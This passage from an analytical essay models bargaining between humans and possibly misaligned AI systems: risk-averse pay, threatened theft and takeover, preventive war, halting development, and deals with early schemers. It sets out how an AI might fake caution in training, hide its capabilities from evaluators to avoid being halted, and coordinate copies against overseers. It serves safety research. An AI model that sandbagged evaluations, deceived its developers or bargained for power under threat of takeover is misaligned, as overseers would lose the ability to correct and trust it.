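Making an AI even more risk-averse would lower its price further, but would also make it more likely to steal small amounts. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or give up that chance and try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but tries to steal the $10 if α is above about 0.07.

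Even at α = 0.01, the AI would steal $71 on those terms. Offering it more would barely help, because a 51% chance of any payment, however large, is worth less to it than a 99% chance of $73. Humans would have to make the payment more certain. At a 99% chance of payment, the AI would cooperate unless it could steal more than the $394 on offer. A highly risk-averse AI might therefore avoid open conflict but still repeatedly steal small amounts if it doubted that its employer would pay.

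### Many copies

A company may run many copies of one AI. If every copy cared as much about the others' pay as about its own, 10 cents a day in total would be enough to keep them all from rebelling. If each cared only about its own pay, humans would have to pay every copy. Thornley and MacAskill recommend doing this to be safe. Paying a million copies would cost about $100,000 a day at α = 0.01, but about $1 billion a day at α = 0.000001.

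Copies might also reason that it is safe to gamble because their wins and losses will average out. With many kinds of risk aversion they would be right, and could agree to act as if they were risk-neutral. The function Thornley and MacAskill recommend avoids this, because it values a set of independent gambles at the sum of their separate values. An AI with α = 0.01 values an even chance of $100 at about $38, so it values a thousand such independent gambles at about $38,000. It would swap them all for a sure $39,000, even though they would almost certainly pay more than $45,000.

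This preference looks foolish but is consistent, so nobody could drain the AI's money by exploiting contradictions in its choices. Thornley and MacAskill take this as a reason to think a sophisticated AI wouldn't reason its way out of the preference. But a real AI would follow the function only approximately. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues note in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) that an AI may drift towards risk neutrality if it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose.

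Averaging matters less for a takeover, because the copies would win or lose together. The bigger danger is that coordinating would raise their chance of winning above their chance of being paid.

### How to train the preference

Companies could write risk aversion into the documents they use to shape a model's character, or train the model on answers to hypothetical choices. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest using real money. A developer could offer the AI $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, train it to make the choice that ranks higher under the target function, and let it spend what it wins, subject to safety checks.

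A more ambitious version adds pay to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to earn as much reward as it can on average. The developer sets the pay so that its value to the target AI rises in proportion to the reward. With α = 0.01, for example, a reward of 1 might come with $60 and a reward of 2 with $230. In training, a certain reward of 1 counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 2. The AI therefore learns to value a sure $60 the same as an even chance of $230 or nothing, which is worth $115 on average. The method works only if the reward can take more than two values.

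The main objection is that an AI's risk aversion might not last, or might never have been real. An AI that wanted the universe could make cautious choices during training in order to be released, then rebel. Thornley and MacAskill admit that an AI already hiding such ambitions could defeat their method. They hope to instil risk aversion before an AI becomes capable of this deception, and cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. They also argue that a wide range of goals would be acceptable, even wanting only paperclips, as long as the AI isn't willing to gamble for them.

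Speed is an advantage, but teaching an AI to be careful with a few dollars does not show how it would act if it had a chance to take over the world, and no developer can safely give it that chance in training.

### Experiments on language models

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. A typical test question gives the model a $70,000 bank balance and a choice of two bets, either of which could wipe it out. The first bet, which stands for cooperation, has an 86% chance of winning $28,000. The second, which stands for rebellion, has a 78% chance of winning $890,000.

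Before training, the small open model Qwen3-8B chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomical. After low-stakes training on worked answers, the rate was about 70%. Two other methods raised it to 52% and 39%. The training carried over impressively well, since the sums differed by a factor of up to 10^98, but Zhang and colleagues say the effect isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. An AI with a 70% chance of passing up each of ten separate opportunities to rebel would pass up all ten less than 3% of the time.

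Dhoot and colleagues instead trained four models to match a written description of a risk-averse character, without showing them the test's format. Two Gemma models came close to behaving as they did when given the description, while two Qwen models absorbed much less of it on average. Statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules about what to do in particular situations. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question close to the break-even point.

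All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards. That could make peace easier, because an impatient AI cares less about distant galaxies, but it could also make a quick theft more attractive.

Without special training, recent models have mostly moved towards risk neutrality. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a fixed number of tokens or a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on this test. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models more often just calculate each option's average payoff and choose the larger. An AI that reasoned this way about a takeover would demand half the universe in return for peace.

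Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 so much so that it often refused to choose. Opus 5's valuation also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately, while those of three rival models didn't shift at all. (Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 is the most stable of the four, but their figures show the opposite.)

Ordinary safety training may make models more cautious. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion across 50 language models. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. This effect is small compared with the extreme risk aversion in Thornley and MacAskill's examples. None of these experiments gave a model a chance to gain real power, so they measure hypothetical choices.

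### Preferences that make peace harder

Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for attitudes, such as risk-seeking, that shrink the set of outcomes an agent prefers to fighting. In the example with even odds and 10% damage, if the AI values a share x at x^a, no deal that both sides prefer to fighting remains once a is above about 1.4. Clifton refers to Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* (2010) for an early discussion of what such preferences would mean for conflict between AIs and humans.

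Spite is another. A spiteful AI counts harm to humans as a gain, which offsets part of what it loses by fighting. Suppose it values each unit that humans lose at s times a unit of its own. It then accepts a deal only if its share is above

p − (c_A − s × c_H) / (1 + s).

Humans still concede up to p + c_H, so the width of the range is

(c_A + c_H) / (1 + s).

With p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_H = 0.2, an AI without spite accepts anything above 0.5, and the range is 0.3 wide. If s = 1, the AI demands at least 0.65 and the range narrows to 0.15. Greater human losses in war raise a spiteful AI's minimum demand. Some range remains unless the AI cares about nothing except making humans worse off.

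An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything short of its preferred settlement. If an AI insists on 90% of the prize and humans will concede at most 80%, they fight, even if the war leaves the AI with far less than 80%. Two unforgiving agents that want different settlements will fight.

In the extreme cases of pure spite and unforgivingness, one agent loses nothing from conflict, by its own values, so no settlement is better than conflict for both sides. Clifton thinks these extremes are quite unlikely. Milder versions are more worrying because they narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to conflict, so a smaller misjudgement or a weaker temptation to break a promise is enough to cause a war.

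Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the AIs that do best relative to their opponents, an AI can get ahead by harming a rival, even if it does somewhat worse itself. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward this, provided the AIs remain competitive without them.

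## How much disagreement and change in power the range can absorb

Each side bargains on its own estimate of who would win, so a range of deals that exists on paper can disappear if the two estimates differ. Suppose the AI puts its own chance of winning at p_A, while humans put the AI's chance at p_H. The AI demands at least p_A − c_A and humans concede at most p_H + c_H, so a deal is possible only if

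p_A − p_H ≤ c_A + c_H.

When both sides agree on the odds, the width of the range equals the total costs of conflict, and that width is the largest disagreement the range can absorb. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 99% and humans put it at 60%, the costs must total at least 0.39 of the prize for a deal to remain possible. If fighting instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, the range can absorb a gap of up to d/(1 − d), so in the same example the war would have to destroy about 28% of the prize.

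Disagreement closes the range only when each side is too hopeful about its own chances. If the AI expected to win 60% of the time and humans expected the AI to win 99% of the time, the range would be 0.39 wider than if they agreed.

The war described earlier, which halves industry for a prize of 30 years of Earth's output, destroys 8.3% of the prize, so a deal is possible if the gap is no more than about nine percentage points. If both sides care about everything reachable in space and the war carries a 1% chance of ruin, the limit falls to about one point. Nobody could forecast an unprecedented war to within one point. But humans would also count their own deaths as a cost. If they valued those deaths at 40% of the prize, a deal would be possible even with the gap between 60% and 99%.

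### Why humans and AI might disagree about the odds

Wei Dai made this argument in the exchange with Barnett. If the AI side thinks it will win with 99% probability and humans give themselves an even chance, each will demand more than the other will grant. For a deal to be possible at those odds, the costs of war would have to total at least 0.49. Barnett agreed that human irrationality could start such a war, but doubted that it would do so by default. He argued that humans are already irrational, yet most of them are not in a war zone at any given time, and that replacing one of two irrational parties with a rational one shouldn't make war more likely. Dai answered that people have far more evidence about wars between humans, which helps them judge their chances.

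Goldstein gives several reasons to expect poor forecasts of a war between humans and AI. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a probability of winning a war. Weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Developers also have little insight into how an AI would pursue its goals in a situation they never tested. He accepts that these problems need not produce disagreement, since both sides might find the war equally hard to predict and settle on similar odds.

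He gives three reasons to expect a gap: AIs may analyse evidence differently, each side has an incentive to bluff, and humans may be overconfident. The first seems the weakest, because AIs that learned from human writing would know much of the same military history. Overconfidence is more worrying, because people who believe that AIs can only ever be docile tools will put the AI's chance of winning at zero. If the AI gives itself even odds, a deal then requires the costs of conflict to be at least half the prize. These people might not even recognise the AI as a party they could negotiate with.

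### Guessing how little the AI would accept

Even if humans admit that they don't know how strong the AI is, they could still end up at war. Powell describes their choice as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer is more likely to satisfy the AI but leaves humans with less if the AI accepts it.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war is either 60% or 80%. The AI knows which, but humans don't. Fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the prize, so the weaker AI would accept half the prize and the stronger one would insist on 70%. Offering 70% guarantees peace and leaves humans with 30%. Offering 50% leaves humans with 50% if they face the weaker AI, but leads to a war worth 10% to them if they face the stronger one. The lower offer is better for humans on average if they think the chance of facing the stronger AI is below 50%.

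| Cost of war to each side | Width of the range | Humans make the low offer if the chance of a strong AI is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |

With a narrow range, humans who were 90% sure that the AI was strong would still do better on average by offering too little.

Goldstein suggests better tests of militarily relevant abilities, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. These would help with honest mistakes. But Powell points out that wars also happen between sides that understand each other well. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long after the fighters should have learned each other's strength. By 1939 Britain had become more certain about Hitler's aims, and it went to war because it would rather fight than satisfy them. Powell argues that such wars happen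 because one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal.

### When the AI is growing stronger

An AI that expects to become stronger can promise humans generous terms for the future, but once it is stronger it will be able to demand better terms for itself. Humans who foresee this may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. Powell shows that peace breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than the value that peace saves.

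If both sides are patient, humans fight when their chance of winning will fall by more than c_A + c_H. The limit on a loss of power is therefore the same as the limit on disagreement. With a range 0.2 wide, humans would tolerate a fall from 50% to 35%, but not to 20%.

If the two sides discount the future, the AI can also secure peace by letting humans have more now. Liu and Wen work out how much a declining side would need to keep the peace in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021). They study trade wars between countries, but the same reasoning applies here. Let p₁ be the humans' chance of winning now and p₂ their chance from the next period onwards. (Elsewhere, p is the AI's chance.) Each period produces a prize of 1, δ is the discount factor, and c is humans' one-off loss from war.

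Fighting now is worth p₁/(1 − δ) − c to humans. If they wait, they get a share x of this period's output. After that, a stronger AI with all the bargaining power gives them only what a later war would be worth, which is p₂/(1 − δ) − c, discounted by δ. For waiting to be at least as good as fighting, x must be at least

(p₁ − δp₂) / (1 − δ) − (1 − δ)c.

The last term, (1 − δ)c, equals c_H, the humans' cost of war as a share of the whole prize. The AI can hand over at most everything produced in the period, so humans fight if the required x is above 1.

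| Humans' chance now | Humans' chance later | Share of current output they need (δ = 0.9, small c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4.10 | War |
| 50% | 40% | 1.40 | War |
| 50% | 45% | 0.95 | Peace |
| 20% | 12% | 0.92 | Peace |
| 20% | 5% | 1.55 | War |
| 10% | 0% | 1.00 | Peace, just |

When war costs almost nothing, avoiding it requires that the AI's chance of winning grow by no more than a factor of 1/δ per period, or about 11% here. An AI whose chance went from 50% to 90% in one period would provoke a war. If the same rise took six periods, growing by an equal percentage in each, humans would never have a reason to fight. The danger of a preventive war is greatest while humans are still strong enough to expect a good result. Humans with a chance of 10% or less would never start one in this example, because one period's output is worth at least as much to them as fighting.

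High costs can also prevent the war. For humans facing a fall from 50% to 10%, a war cost of 40% of the prize is enough to keep the peace. Taken literally, the formula requires a cost of more than three times the whole prize, because it treats a later war as worth less than nothing to humans, even though they could accept nothing instead of fighting.

AI systems become more capable fairly predictably as they get more computing power and data, but Goldstein thinks that some abilities may appear abruptly and that AIs may speed up their own improvement. He notes Fearon's view that rational parties may still be able to reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden shifts more dangerous. A sudden shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or strengthen its defences. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a shift of this kind.

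An AI can also demand more as it becomes less dependent on human work, even if its chance of winning stays the same. Suppose an AI has a constant 90% chance of winning, but its cost of conflict falls from 0.7 of the prize to 0.05. The least it would accept then rises from 20% of the prize to 85%. Humans would gain a great deal by stopping this change before it happened, but fighting to prevent it would gain them little because they would probably lose.

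### Halting development

In Mohseni's model of such a choice, humans and an AI make an agreement in a first period. Humans can then halt the move to more capable and independent AI and keep their existing terms, which they do if they expect the next agreement to be worse for them. Halting is wasteful if some later division would leave at least one side better off and neither worse off. No wasteful halts would occur if the AI could bind itself in advance to such a division.

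In Mohseni's example, the AI's potential output rises from 2 units to 100. With an AI that doesn't care about humans, wasteful halts occur in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power that Mohseni tested. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%. It falls to 43% at 0.99 and reaches zero only at about 0.998. (These are shares of a grid, not forecasts.)

Moderate alignment makes halting more common because it gives humans more to lose. At an alignment of 0.8, the AI leaves humans all the resources in the first period. Technology then improves enough that humans would be just as well off with 30% of the resources, and the AI could use the other 70%. But a later AI with enough bargaining power would leave them less than 30%, so humans halt and neither side benefits from the better technology.

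Halting may still be humans' best option, despite the waste, if the AI cannot make a promise they can believe. But they might be unable to halt, because a company that stopped could lose its lead to a rival. Mohseni recommends building ways to bind the AI while humans can still halt it, because a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. Those methods would have to restrain a system that might eventually outthink whoever enforces them.

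Slowing development is a less drastic option. Liu and Wen cite a model by Schram in which a declining state avoids a full war by using low-level conflict to delay its rival's rise. Limits on the rate of AI improvement could do the same without violence. Goldstein proposes such limits, including a ban on AI systems improving other AI systems. In the formula, such limits turn one large fall in the humans' chances into several small ones.

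### Why a strong AI might pretend to be weak

A threat to halt strong AIs gives them a reason to hide their strength. In another of Mohseni's models, evaluators test an AI, and humans would halt it if they knew it was highly capable. The AI gains V if it keeps running. It loses something by hiding its abilities, and the evaluators catch it with probability η. Hiding still benefits the AI on average whenever that loss is less than (1 − η)V. For example, if running is worth 100 to the AI, hiding loses it 10 and the evaluators catch 30% of attempts, the AI gains 60 on average by hiding. The evaluators would have to catch at least 90% of attempts to eliminate that gain.

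Aligned AIs hide their strength too, because they expect humans to halt them along with the dangerous ones. A low score is therefore poor evidence that an AI is weak, and finding that an AI has hidden its strength is not evidence that it is misaligned. This result requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, because if they were common, humans would have to distrust low scores as well.

The claim about aligned AIs is the most doubtful part, since the model includes no particular reason for them to be honest. Training an AI not to deceive its developers would make it less willing to hide, perhaps enough to change the result. Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, because that gives every capable AI the same reason to hide.

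Hiding its strength also makes a later deal harder for an AI to reach. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning but has convinced humans that it has only a 60% chance. If the costs of conflict total 0.2, humans would not concede enough to satisfy it, because the two estimates differ by 0.3. The AI would have to reveal its strength to get a deal, but that might be its worst option until it could survive an attempt to halt it.

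### Deals with AIs that cannot yet win

Since 2025, researchers have looked for deals that humans could make with misaligned AIs before those AIs become strong enough to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developers to replace it soon. If it helped a later AI take over, that AI might have quite different goals and no reason to help it in return. It could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its own developers failed to give it the goals they wanted even with more freedom to experiment.

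Humans could offer this AI money or a share of future resources. In return, it might stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws or disclose the signals its copies use to coordinate. It might also reveal its own misalignment, which Thornley and MacAskill would pay for too.

For example, suppose the early AI has a 1% chance of lasting control, a later AI has a 30% chance and humans have the remaining 69%. If the early AI helps humans, the later AI's chance falls to 20% and humans' chance rises to 80%. The early AI would want at least one percentage point of the expected future in return, and humans could give it as many as 11 points without being worse off. The range is ten points wide even if a fight between humans and the early AI would destroy nothing, because the gain comes at the later AI's expense.

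A weak AI would accept a smaller share, which also leaves more room for mistrust. Suppose a risk-neutral AI has a chance p of taking over and thinks humans will keep their promise with probability q. Ignoring the costs of fighting, humans have to promise it more than p/q of the prize.

| AI's chance of takeover | Price if it thinks payment is 90% likely | Price at 50% | Price at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
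| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% | No deal | No deal |
| 95% | No deal | No deal | No deal |

So humans could buy off an AI with a 1% chance even if it expected them to break four promises out of five.

There may be little time to make such deals. If AI progress is fast, developers might go within months from having a system they can control without paying it to having one that no longer needs their offer. A deal is worth little to humans while they can control the system for free, and may be impossible once it doesn't need what they offer. The negotiators may also lack the authority to promise what the AI wants. A company can offer money or computing time, but it cannot commit future governments to handing over part of the universe.

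### Making promises believable

An AI has good reasons to doubt an offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what AIs remember and perceive, and regularly test them with invented situations. An AI that admitted to being misaligned might learn that the offer was a test and be retrained instead of paid. Even a real payment would be insecure, because the AI couldn't sue if someone took its money.

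One remedy is a rule that developers never deceive AIs about deals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out a policy that a company might adopt. The policy helps only if the AI believes that the company has adopted it, and a developer able to plant false beliefs in the AI could plant that belief too. Redwood Research suggests a marker that only the company can insert into a conversation, and a commitment never to lie when the marker is present. Developers could still use deception in safety tests by leaving the marker out. An AI skilled in machine learning might also be able to judge how hard evidence would be to fake.

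To handle payment, Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, so the AI would not have to rely on the company that wanted to control it. Humans could also build a record of keeping deals by making small ones with current models and paying at once. These deals don't require settling whether AIs are conscious. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says that what matters is whether they respond to incentives.

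Humans also have reasons to doubt AIs' promises. They can check a security flaw or a demonstration of hidden abilities quickly, but might take years to find out whether an AI had sabotaged a research project. A promise never to attempt a takeover is even harder to verify. For this reason, *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests delaying payment. The AIs would promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans would pay them later if checks showed that they had complied.

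Redwood Research would likewise have a third party hold most of the money until humans had better tools for establishing what the AI had done. An AI waiting for payment would have a reason to keep humans in control, since a hostile successor might not honour the debt. But delayed payment wouldn't attract an AI that cared only about the near future, and it would require humans to keep their word for years after receiving the help. Paying immediately for help that humans can check immediately avoids both problems.

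It may also be unclear who has agreed to a deal. A model can behave differently in different conversations, so the copies doing the work may not share the commitments of the copy that accepted. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement or including a summary of it in later instructions. Such measures are probably unnecessary for a single confession, which needs only one copy to cooperate, but essential for a promise not to sabotage two years of research.
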